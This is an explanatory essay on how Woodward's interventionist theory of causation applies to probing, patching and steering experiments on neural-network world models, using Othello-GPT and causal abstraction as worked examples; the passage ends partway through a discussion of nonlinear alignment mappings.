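# What counts as a valid intervention when testing an AI's internal world model

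## World models, representations and interventions

A world model is an internal state of a neural network that has a simple mapping to the state of the situation described by the inputs, and that the network uses to produce its output. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs are correct. Nobody writes the resulting procedure, so good performance does not show how the network achieves it. The network may rely on a long list of surface correlations or on something closer to a map of the situation.

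To test whether a network has an internal world model, researchers look for an internal state that seems to correspond to the situation the input describes, change something inside the network or in its input, and observe the output. A change that disturbs several things at once, or that puts the network into a condition no ordinary input produces, can alter the output without being evidence of what the network represents. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation around this sort of problem. In his theory, roughly, X causes Y if a suitable intervention on X would change Y.

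### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on another. These numbers are the network's activations for the input it is processing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the standard picture, in which each list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a property of the input may correspond to a direction in that space.

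The networks behind current chatbots are transformers, which read their input as tokens (words, parts of words or, in a game, moves). For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its result to that vector. Attention layers bring in information from the streams of earlier tokens, while other layers process what is already in the stream. After the final layer, the network converts the last token's stream into a score for every possible next token.

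### Othello-GPT

The best-known test case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to continue games of Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it sandwiches one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The sandwiched discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares hold discs, but a disc's colour may have changed several times since it was placed.

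Othello-GPT received only lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, because the four centre squares start out occupied, and the input contained no information that C4 lies below B4 or that there was a board. The network has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it ranked an illegal next move first in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. A second copy, trained on about 112,000 championship games, did so in 5.17% of cases.

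To test whether the model had memorised the games, the team trained another copy on data without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. They then tested the new copy on the full range of games, and its error rate was 0.02%. Memorised move sequences cannot explain this result, because the sequences that open at C5 were missing from the training data, although some of the boards they produce can also arise from other openings.

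The next step was to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the network's activations. The researcher runs many games through the network, pairs the activations after each move with the true contents of a square, and trains the probe to predict the contents from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. Linear probes that classified squares as "black", "white" or "empty" got at least 20% of them wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% error rate on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer.

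That result raises the suspicion, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, that the probe computed the board and the network did not. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of about 25% on the random network, so they could not construct the board from just any scrambling of the moves. This only partly answers the suspicion, because a trained network might arrange the moves in a way that makes the board easier for the probe to compute, without computing the board itself.

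Relabelling the squares did more to remove the doubt, because it allowed linear probes to work, and these are too simple to compute much of the board themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. "Black" means "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a weighted sum cannot undo that switching. With the new labels, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports linear probe accuracy rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three.

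### What a probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that a researcher can recover the board from the activations, but not that the network ever does so. Millière and Buckner illustrate this in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* with the example of block letters that spell a word and are thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but hardly anyone would say that the pond represents it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same gap using two steps, from input to internal state and from internal state to output. Probing provides evidence about only the first step.

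Some of the confusion comes from the word "representation". Machine-learning researchers often use it for any intermediate activation, and in that sense the network has representations by definition. Philosophers use it more narrowly, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends the philosophical distinction between the vehicle (the activations that encode something) and the content (what they encode, such as a white disc on E6).

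For the narrower sense Millière and Buckner adopt three requirements from Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*:

1. The pattern of activations carries information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. The activations can misrepresent the property.

A good probe is enough to show that a model's activations carry information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, Harding proposes reducing it, leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model must supply the verb after "the man with the children". If the experimenter has removed the information about singular and plural, the model should have trouble choosing between "is" and "are". A shift from "is" to "was" would be a sign of some other damage.

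The third requirement, misrepresentation, is easy to confuse with having no representation at all. If the activations carry no information about E6, the model has no representation of that square that could be wrong. In a case of misrepresentation, the activations normally track E6, but on this occasion the later layers treat them as indicating the wrong colour. Harding's test is to correct the state and see whether the output improves. The championship copy of Othello-GPT would be a good model to try this on, because it makes an illegal move in about one case in twenty. If correcting the encoded board made the move legal, the error was in the encoded board. If not, the error is probably in how the later layers use it.

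*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) keeps conditions close to the first two but drops the third, misrepresentation, because a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is good enough for a driver who stays on them, and someone holding a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. This seems right as an argument against defining representation by success, but it matters less to an experimenter. Anyone who edits the encoded board makes it false of the actual game and then checks whether the predicted moves follow the false board, which only makes sense if the activations can misrepresent the board.

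### A definition with maps

The mathematical version of a world model is in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025). It splits the network at some internal point and asks whether two routes from the world to a simplified description of it agree:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

On the left, someone reads the description off the world directly. On the right, the world produces an input (α), the first part of the network turns the input into an internal state (f₁), and a function g reads the description off that state. Filled in for Othello-GPT, the pieces are these:

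| Symbol | What it stands for | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the game in progress |
| α | observation | writing down the moves |
| X | input | the list of moves |
| f₁ | first part of the network | the layers up to a chosen one |
| Z | internal state | the activations after that layer |
| f₂ | rest of the network | the remaining layers |
| Y | output | a score for each possible next move |
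| M | simplified description of the world | "mine", "yours" or "empty" for each square |
| g | map from internal state to description | the probe |
| φ₁ | map from world to description | looking at the board |

Both g and φ₁ must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand, such as linear functions for g. Without that restriction the definition is trivial, because one could choose any g and call its output the description. A very complicated g would also reveal more about the input data than about the network.

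Further conditions are needed to exclude the remaining trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the input. For example, language models contain linear maps of geography, but word co-occurrence statistics already contain rough ones, so the network may have contributed little. The condition also matters in Othello. A square is occupied if it held a starting disc or a move has been played there, so occupancy is a linear function of the move list. The network has to work out the colours of the discs, so a probe that found only which squares were empty would be unimpressive. A companion condition, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call *emergent*, excludes cases where an equally simple function could compute M from the output.

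The *causal* condition concerns the second half of the network. For some aspect A of the output, which a function h picks out, there must be a function φ₂ from the description to A such that

φ₂ ∘ g = h ∘ f₂

For Othello-GPT, A could be the set of moves that the network ranks as playable, and φ₂ would then be the rules of the game. The coding matters here too, because "mine" and "yours" are enough to determine the legal moves, while "black" and "white" also require knowing whose turn it is. The description need not determine the whole output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When researchers fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote positive ones, although the neuron alone could not determine the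 next character.

The causal equation can hold by accident on ordinary games. Suppose the internal state has two parts that both encode the board, but the later layers read only the second. A probe on the first part would satisfy the equation in every game, even though that part has no effect on the model's output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore suggest testing the equation on internal states beyond those that inputs produce, which requires changing the state directly.

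A positive result may reveal a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour, because real networks satisfy the definition's equations only approximately. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to combine its representation of the board with brittle rules of thumb. A positive result also doesn't show that the network simulates the effects of actions, because the definition only requires it to represent a state. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) follows a common, stronger usage, in which a world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. A network could meet the weaker standard by encoding where the discs are now, without working out which discs a possible move would flip.

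### Patching, steering and editing the environment

Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the board state encoded in the model, and the predicted moves largely changed to match. Their method was one of several, and researchers now mostly rely on the methods below.

In activation patching, a researcher records activations from one run of the network (the source) and uses them to replace the corresponding activations in another run (the target). For example, the source might be an Othello game that leaves a white disc on E6, and the target a game of the same length that leaves a black disc there. The researcher then checks whether the patched target run favours moves that need the white disc.

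In steering, the researcher adds a vector chosen to push the activations toward some property. With Othello-GPT, the researcher could add the probe's direction for "mine" on E6 in a game where E6 is "yours".

An environment edit changes the input or the simulated world and lets the network compute its own internal state. In Othello, a researcher could replace one earlier move with another legal one so that the later flips leave E6 white instead of black.

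Any of these might change the moves that Othello-GPT predicts. Which of them would show that the network uses a board?

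## Woodward's conditions for an intervention, applied to a network

A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not bring rain, because low air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm. A probe's reading could be like that needle. It may follow the board closely because the list of moves determines both the reading and the board, while the network computes its next move from something else.

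How the experimenter moves the needle also matters. Suppose she checks the air pressure every morning and freely chooses to set the needle to match. The pressure no longer pushes the needle, but the needle still predicts storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case against an older theory that a cause is whatever a free agent could use to bring about the effect. Placebos cause a different problem for that theory, because patients may recover faster after somebody gives them a pill even if the drug in it does nothing. A theory that explains causation through manipulation therefore needs criteria for which manipulations count.

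### Woodward's two definitions

Woodward's full definition of causation, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. X can also contribute to Y through a chain of direct causes, provided that some intervention on X would change Y while all the variables in the set that aren't on the chain stay fixed.

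The other definition says what an intervention is. Let I stand for the experimenter's action. (The letters here are Woodward's and have nothing to do with the X, Y and Z in the earlier table.) I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. Control: I causes X (I → X).
2. Switch: for certain values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its usual causes.
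3. No side route: every causal path from I to Y runs through X (I → X → Y, possibly with further steps in between).
4. Independence: I is statistically independent of every variable Z that causes Y by a path that avoids X.

The hand-set needle that follows the air pressure breaks the independence condition, and the placebo has a side route.

Both definitions use the word "cause", so they cannot explain causation to someone who lacks the concept, but they are still useful in an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that checking whether I is an intervention on X requires knowing how I affects X and whether I affects Y by some other route, but not whether X causes Y. With a neural network, much of this knowledge is easy to get because the researcher can list every connection. It is much less clear what the numbers passing along those connections represent.

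### Pearl's do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives a more mechanical account. Each variable in a model has an equation that computes it from its direct causes. To intervene, one deletes the equation for X, writes X = x₀ in its place and leaves all the other equations alone. Pearl writes this as do(X = x₀), which is different from observing that X has the value x₀. For the barometer,

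P(storm | needle low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm).

Overwriting activations is close to a literal do-operation, because the researcher's code replaces the step that computed them and the remaining layers run as before. Unlike the do-operator, Woodward's account places conditions on the process that sets X, and it defines an intervention on X with respect to a particular effect Y.

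The do-operator is hard to apply to a world model because it works by replacing an equation, and Othello-GPT has no line of code that computes only the contents of E6. To carry out do(E6 = "mine"), a researcher must first decide which numbers in the network to change, and changing those numbers may also affect other things the network computes.

### Fat-handed interventions

Suppose a doctor suspects that headaches cause allergic rashes. She gives a painkiller to a patient who has both, and the headache goes away and the rash fades. Hoffmann-Kolss (2023) uses this case in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism* to show that the test can mislead. If the painkiller also acts directly on rashes, the result is not evidence that headaches cause them. Such an intervention is fat-handed, meaning that it is intended to change one variable but also changes others that affect the outcome by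 a separate route.

Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends partly on the outcome being studied and has little to do with how carefully the intervention is carried out. The doctor may measure the dose to the milligram and still have a fat-handed intervention on the headache. The same pill would be a good way to find out whether the headache was keeping the patient awake, as long as it had no other effect on sleep.

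### The four conditions in Othello-GPT

In an example position, E5 holds one of the player's own discs, E6 holds one of the opponent's, and E7 is empty. Playing on E7 is legal because it sandwiches the disc on E6, and no other line makes the move legal. If the network represents the board and applies the rules to it, changing X, the represented content of E6, from "yours" to "mine" should lower Y, the score of E7, because there would be nothing left to sandwich.

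An edit can fail the control condition by not changing X. A steering vector may be too weak, or it may lie along a direction that the probe picks up but the later layers do not use. The score of E7 then does not change, and the experiment has not tested the hypothesis.

Overwriting the activations replaces them with values that don't depend on the moves in the target game, but it may act as a switch only locally. Attention in later layers can still bring in information from earlier moves, and those layers might write "yours" back into the residual stream. Steering is not a switch even locally, because the resulting activations still depend partly on what the network computed from the game.

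Strictly, then, steering fails Woodward's switch condition, but this doesn't seem very serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Eberhardt and Scheines on "soft" interventions, which add a new source of variation to X and leave its usual causes in place. For example, an experiment might give people random sums of money on top of what they already earn. This can reveal an effect of income as long as the sums are unrelated to people's other income. Biologists routinely do the same sort of thing, according to Baetu's *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*. Making a cell overexpress a gene, for instance, changes the concentration of the gene's product without fixing it at a value.

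Side routes are a bigger problem. If a researcher copies the whole residual stream from another game, the copy includes E5 and all the other squares as well as E6. Othello flips discs in lines, so a source game with a different disc on E6 may well have a different one on E5 too. If E5 changes from "mine" to "yours", E7 becomes illegal because the player has no disc at the far end of the line. The score then falls as the hypothesis about E6 predicted, even if changing E6 had no effect.

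Editing the environment has a similar drawback. Replacing an earlier move puts a disc on a different square and can change many later flips. With enough searching, a researcher might find two games whose final boards differ only at E6. But the lists of moves would still differ, and a network that relies partly on rules of thumb about the moves could respond to that difference.

The independence condition concerns which positions the researcher chooses to edit. Suppose a researcher edits E6 only in late positions and compares them with unedited early positions. Late positions have fewer empty squares, so the score of E7 might differ even without the edit. An experimenter who sets the needle to match the air pressure makes the same mistake. The researcher can easily avoid it here by running the same game twice and making the edit in only one run.

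Biologists have to work much harder than network researchers to make treated and untreated groups start out alike. Baetu describes laboratories that breed genetically identical strains and synchronise cells to the same stage of their cycle. A network starts from the same state each time it processes the same moves. Most of the remaining difficulty is with what Baetu calls accuracy, meaning whether the intervention changed only its intended target.

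### Precise on the vector, imprecise on the square

Let h be the last token's residual stream after a chosen layer. Overwriting h satisfies all four of Woodward's conditions, with h as the cause. The code sets h, its previous value no longer matters, the edit can reach the output only through h, and the unedited run of the same game provides the comparison. If the score of E7 changes, h caused the change.

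This is true but not very interesting, since the network computes its scores from h. The hypothesis, however, was about E6. Whether writing a new h is an intervention on E6 depends on what else h encodes and how the edit changes that other information.

The arithmetic is simple if the squares are encoded linearly. Let wⱼ, the direction for some property j, be the list of weights that a linear probe uses for it, so that the property's score is the weighted sum wⱼ · h (a dot product). Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is the added direction and α its strength. Each property's score then changes by

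α (wⱼ · v).

So the edit changes E6 alone only if wⱼ · v = 0 for every other property j that affects the outcome. In a toy case with two dimensions instead of Othello-GPT's 512, let (1, 0) be the direction for "mine" on E6 and (0.6, 0.8) the direction for "yours" on E5. The obvious edit, adding five times the E6 direction, raises the "mine" score on E6 by 5, but it also raises the "yours" score on E5 by 3, and both changes tend to make E7 illegal. Adding five times (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the E6 score by 4 and leaves the E5 score unchanged.

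Both edits change h with equal precision. Only the edit along the E6 direction is fat-handed, and only when it is described as a change to the high-level variable E6, so inspecting the code that makes the edit would not reveal the fault.

In the real network, leaving the other 63 squares alone means satisfying at most 189 equations, one for each of three labels per square. Since v has 512 numbers, a suitable v will usually exist. But it would be surgical only relative to the probes, which is a weaker guarantee than we want, because the later layers may use somewhat different directions for the squares than the probes do, and h may encode things no probe has been trained to detect.

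Woodward defines an intervention on X with respect to a particular Y, so a side effect does no harm if it has no influence on Y. An edit to E6 that also disturbs A1 can still test the effect of E6 on E7's score, provided that A1 doesn't influence that score in that position. The same edit would be a bad test of how E6 affects the network's whole list of moves.

### Variables made of other variables

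Even an edit that changed no other square would seem to break Woodward's original conditions. The network cannot switch from representing E6 as "yours" to "mine" without its activations changing, and the activations cause the output. So changing the high-level variable also changes another cause of the output.

Philosophers know this problem from the debate about minds and brains. They say that mental states supervene on brain states if a mental state can never change without a change in the brain. Take a mental state M that supervenes on a brain state P without being identical to it, and suppose that P causes a muscle to contract. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues as follows:

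1. M causes the contraction only if some possible intervention changes M and is independent of every cause of the contraction whose path does not run through M.
2. P is a cause of that kind. Supervenience is not a causal relation, so P's path to the muscle does not run through M.
3. Every change in M comes with a change in P.
4. So no intervention on M with respect to the contraction is possible, and M does not cause it.

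Baumgartner's example is Shamus, who believes that speculative assets promise high profits and moves his arm toward the phone to call his investment banker. When he is told about the credit crunch, his muscles relax. Most people would say the news changed his behaviour by changing his mind, but it also changed his brain, so telling him fails Woodward's conditions for an intervention. Applied to Othello-GPT, the argument means that no edit, however careful, could show that representing E6 as "mine" lowers the score of E7. Under Woodward's 2003 definition, that causal claim would be false. His 2008 paper instead treats such claims as ill-defined, a shift that Baumgartner traces in detail in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, but neither verdict is much use to an experimenter.

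Woodward's *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011 preprint, article published in 2015) replies that arguments of this type hold the wrong variables fixed. Low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease, high-density cholesterol prevents it, and total cholesterol is defined as the sum of the two. Testing the effect of low-density cholesterol by varying it while holding both high-density and total cholesterol constant would be absurd, because the definition makes this impossible. That impossibility is not evidence that low-density cholesterol is harmless.

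Woodward therefore amends the conditions. The bans on side routes and correlated causes no longer apply to variables tied to X by supervenience or definition. The definition of a cause gets a matching exemption, so testing whether a mental state is a cause does not require holding the brain fixed while changing the mind. Variables with ordinary causal or correlational links to X and Y must still be held fixed.

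Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, grants that the amended theory allows mental states to have physical effects, but doubts that the cholesterol example supports it. Total cholesterol is just a sum, while the philosophers who hoped for Woodward's help think that the mind does not reduce to the brain. For Baumgartner, that difference matters to whether the brain state could confound the experiment. Baetu objects on more practical grounds that changing M and P together in an experiment cannot show which of them made the difference, and that declaring one of them exempt adds no evidence. Biologists also have hardly any independent evidence about which mental states supervene on which brain states.

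I think these objections are much weaker for networks.

The represented content of E6, as measured by a probe, is by definition a function of the activations, and the researcher has the formula. That makes it more like total cholesterol than like a mind that resists reduction. Gebharter (2024) examines the premise that the mental supervenes on the physical, and the corresponding premise for a probe reading is true by construction. Someone who thinks a representation is something more than the activations and what the network does with them would still face the objections, but testing a world model doesn't require that view.

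The exemption should cover only the part of the activations that fixes the represented content of E6. Because E6 depends on h, one could instead exempt all of h. But every route from the edit to the output runs through h, so copying in the entire state of another game would then count as an intervention on E6. The content of E5 is a separate variable and must stay unchanged.

In the cholesterol example, raising the total by adding low-density cholesterol does harm, while adding high-density cholesterol protects, so "the effect of raising total cholesterol" is ambiguous. Similarly, many different vectors will make a probe classify E6 as "mine". If some of them lower the score of E7 and others raise it, then "setting E6 to mine" does not describe a single intervention, and the researcher may need a better variable.

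Research on mechanisms treats levels differently. The philosopher Carl Craver counts a part as relevant to a mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole and changing the whole changes the part. This looks like causation running both ways between a thing and its own components, which many philosophers consider incoherent. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, argues that this two-way causation is only apparent because the interventions are fat-handed, meaning that they change part and whole together without either causing the other.

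For a network, this means that a probe reading taken at the edited layer is not an effect of the edit. If a researcher adds the "mine" direction and the probe at that layer then reads "mine", the probe is only measuring the change the researcher made. A changed reading several layers later could be an effect, and so could a lower score for E7.

*Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* allows an intervention to change several levels at once, provided it is surgical within each level. An edit to E6 would be acceptable if it changed no other relevant square and altered only the activations that encode E6. This seems the most workable standard for representations, because it permits the unavoidable change in activations but still rules out the change to E5.

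### Invariance

A causal claim does not have to hold under every possible intervention. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it only until the weight is too great, but the weight still causes the stretching. Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it is stable under interventions, and a relationship can be invariant under some interventions but not others. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, notes that on Woodward's view an adequate explanation need not give the right value of the effect under all interventions.

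Suppose steering E6 toward "mine" lowers E7's score at moderate strengths, but at fifty times that strength the network ranks moves at random. The failure at the extreme, where the activations may be unlike any that real games produce, does not refute the claim about moderate strengths. A researcher should report the range over which the relationship held, because an effect at one carefully chosen strength supports a world model much less than an effect across many strengths and games.

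The effect also depends on the background. For a fixed position B, the causal effect of changing X from x′ to x is

Y under do(X = x) in B − Y under do(X = x′) in B.

Under the rules of Othello, changing E6 should make little difference if another line also makes E7 legal. Averaging over all positions would hide this pattern.

Hoffmann-Kolss points out that one intervention on X that changes Y is enough to make X causally relevant, but one that leaves Y unchanged does not rule out that another would change it. A backup can also hide a real cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gene complex that becomes active only when another stops working, so disabling the original leaves the trait intact. A geneticist can keep the backup switched off and then vary the original. If a network held two copies of E6, a researcher would likewise have to hold one fixed while editing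 the other.

On the interventionist reading, a more specific prediction, such as "if E6 were set to 'mine', the score of E7 would fall", has to hold for every way of setting E6 to "mine" within the stated background. A single clean counterexample would show that the background or the variable needs revising.

The breadth of that prediction is also a reason to talk about squares, even though the activations already determine the output. Blanchard discusses a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, which pecks when it sees a scarlet shape. Saying that it pecked because the shape was scarlet wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a crimson one. If many different vectors that encode "mine" on E6 lower the score of E7, then citing one exact vector is misleading in the same way, and "E6 is mine" better describes what the output depends on.

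## Choosing the variables

If different ways of setting E6 to "mine" have different effects, the experiment will not have a single answer, however carefully researchers make the edit. They therefore have to choose the variables before they choose the intervention.

### Total cholesterol, with numbers

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through the cholesterol example with invented figures. Their researchers study the total without knowing that it combines high-density (HDL) and low-density (LDL) cholesterol:

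| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

For a patient with low levels of both HDL and LDL, a diet that raises HDL brings total cholesterol to medium and cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. A diet that raises LDL brings the total to the same level but doubles the risk.

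Even a large, well-run randomised trial would not reveal the problem. Suppose three quarters of the treated patients get the diet that raises LDL and the rest get the other diet. Their average risk is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10% = 62.5%, so a higher total looks harmful. If the proportions are reversed, the average is 27.5% and a higher total looks protective.

Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous if the value it sets does not determine the values of the underlying causes. Without further information, they think the most informative answer is the whole range of effects, here 10% or 80%. "Can't tell" is also acceptable, but a single figure is misleading.

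A sum can be a good variable for studying some effects. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and both diets lead to a risk of 30%, so the total has a determinate effect on heart disease. But the diets still differ in their effect on another disease, which only HDL causes. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, concludes that an intervention is well defined only relative to an effect of interest. On this view, researchers should ask whether to use a variable as a cause in a particular study, not whether it is a cause in general.

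A steering experiment that adds one vector and reports an average effect could have the same fault as the diet trials. A researcher can check for this fairly easily by setting E6 to "mine" in several ways, such as with patches from different source games and vectors from separately trained probes, and comparing the effects on E7.

### Woodward's criteria

In 2016 Woodward proposed criteria for choosing variables when the aim is causal explanation. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven, which amount to the following:

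1. There is a clear answer to what would happen if someone intervened on the variable.
2. Changing it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
3. Someone could, in principle, set it independently of the values of the others.
4. The variables satisfy the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, each variable is statistically independent of everything except its own effects.
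5. The causal relationships between the variables are as close to deterministic as possible.
6. Those relationships are stable when background conditions change.
7. The resulting graph of causes and effects matches the real dependencies.

Total cholesterol fails the second criterion. The squares of an Othello board do well on determinism, because the board and whose turn it is determine the legal moves under the rules.

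It is less certain that the network relies on the same variables throughout a game. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read all 64 squares correctly. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler variable, such as "empty and surrounded", may be enough to predict them. Edits to the encoded board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network was still using the board.

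Rice objects that Woodward's criteria help only those who want causal explanations, and that scientists mostly choose from the variables their measurements and methods make available. This "tyranny of availability" seems a fair description of probing. Researchers test for the state of each board square partly because a short program can label it in millions of games, but a network may rely on a variable that nobody has labels for.

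### Variables that change together

The third criterion, independent setting, excludes some perfectly respectable variables. In Friend (2021), in *Intervening on time derivatives*, a car drives toward a speed gun. The car's velocity affects the reading and its position does not. But the two are linked, because position is the starting point plus accumulated velocity:

x(t) = x₀ + ∫ v dt

Woodward's test for a direct cause requires changing the velocity while holding the position fixed. Suppose the car starts 100 metres from the gun. After two seconds it is 80 metres away if it travels at 10 metres per second, and 60 metres away if it travels at 20. To put it 60 metres away in both cases, the experimenter must start the slower car at 80 metres. The starting point then depends on the chosen speed, so the two interventions are not independent, as the test requires them to be.

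Friend keeps position in the model, although leaving it out would avoid the conflict, because some devices respond to both speed and position. For example, a radar might give a warning when speed divided by distance passes a threshold. Friend instead allows interventions that disturb other variables, provided the experimenter coordinates them so that the disturbances cancel, as happens when the experimenter adjusts the starting point to the speed.

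Othello-GPT has a similar pair of variables. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found that it linearly encodes both the board and which discs the last move flipped. Flips are the difference between one board and the next, much as velocity is the rate of change of position. A disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who made the move, so it must be "yours" for the player about to move. If E6 has just flipped and a researcher sets it to "mine" but leaves "just flipped" in place, the two variables form a combination that no game contains.

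The flip signal has its own effect on the predicted moves. When the team subtracted it for a disc that had just flipped, the predictions shifted toward those for a board on which the disc had not flipped. Measured against that board, average errors per position fell from 1.686 to 0.486. An experimenter could follow Friend and change both variables together, but the result would then be evidence about the pair, not about the disc's colour alone.

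### What "mine" and "yours" changed

In 2022 the linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on "black", "white" and "empty" failed, and they concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form. A year later *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* compared the two ways of labelling on the same network:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
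|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely contents for a square at that stage of the game gives 61.8% accuracy. About half the squares in the data are empty, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed the colours of the rest at random would score roughly 75%.

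A little algebra shows why the linear probe could not do better on colours. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when m and p are equal. Suppose the network encodes m and p linearly, and that some weighted sum am + bp + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

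a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, so c > 0,

while the two white cases require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, so c < 0.

No weights can satisfy both. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by p, which is why it succeeded with the old labels.

Some evidence for the new labels doesn't depend on probes. Some of the network's attention heads (the parts that fetch information from earlier moves) attend only to the player's own moves and others only to the opponent's, so each of these heads switches between black's and white's moves every turn.

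The labels also matter for interventions. An experimenter can push a square toward "mine" with the same vector on every turn. No single vector makes E6 black on every turn, because that requires pushing toward "mine" on black's turns and toward "yours" on white's.

### Causal abstraction

The squares and rules of Othello form a small causal model of what Othello-GPT might be computing. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a model correctly describes a network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use it as a common language for many methods, including activation patching and steering.

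The theory compares a high-level model, which has a few variables and simple equations, with the network. Each high-level variable corresponds to some part of the network, often a set of directions spread over many activations. Let τ be the function that translates a state of the network into values of the high-level variables. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if, for every high-level intervention i and the matching network intervention j,

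τ(state of the network after j) = state of the high-level model after i.

A task that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use in their experiments makes a good example. The input is four items, a, b, c and d. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible high-level model has three variables besides the inputs:

L = (a equals b), R = (c equals d), Y = (L equals R).

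To test L, the researcher patches the activations that supposedly encode it, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. Here the four items are letters:

| Run | Input | L | R | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A A B C | true | false | false |
| Source | A B C C | false | true | false |
| Target with L from the source | A A B C | false | false | true |

Without the patch, both runs should output "false". If the patched run outputs "true", the patch cannot merely have copied the source's answer.

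Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such patches after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction:

accuracy = (number of patches with matching outputs) / (number of patches tested).

A score needs a baseline, such as the score of a patch that does nothing. In this task, changing L always changes Y, so if the source and target have different values of L in half the pairs, a patch that does nothing will still match the prediction in the other half and score 50%. In a task where most patches should leave the output unchanged, the same patch would score much higher.

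Even a perfect score for L does not show that R is a separate variable. A model that computes L and then compares it with c and d in a single step, without R, makes the same predictions for every patch of L. Telling the two models apart requires patching R as well.

### A mapping that can fit anything

Before patching L, the researcher has to find where the network encodes it. The usual approach is to apply an invertible mapping to the activations, assign some of the resulting coordinates to L, swap those coordinates between runs, and then reverse the mapping. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, learns a linear mapping by optimisation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

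Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, some mapping will align any network with any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
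5. The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. For example, the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers if we ignore rounding, although the third can fail in some language models.

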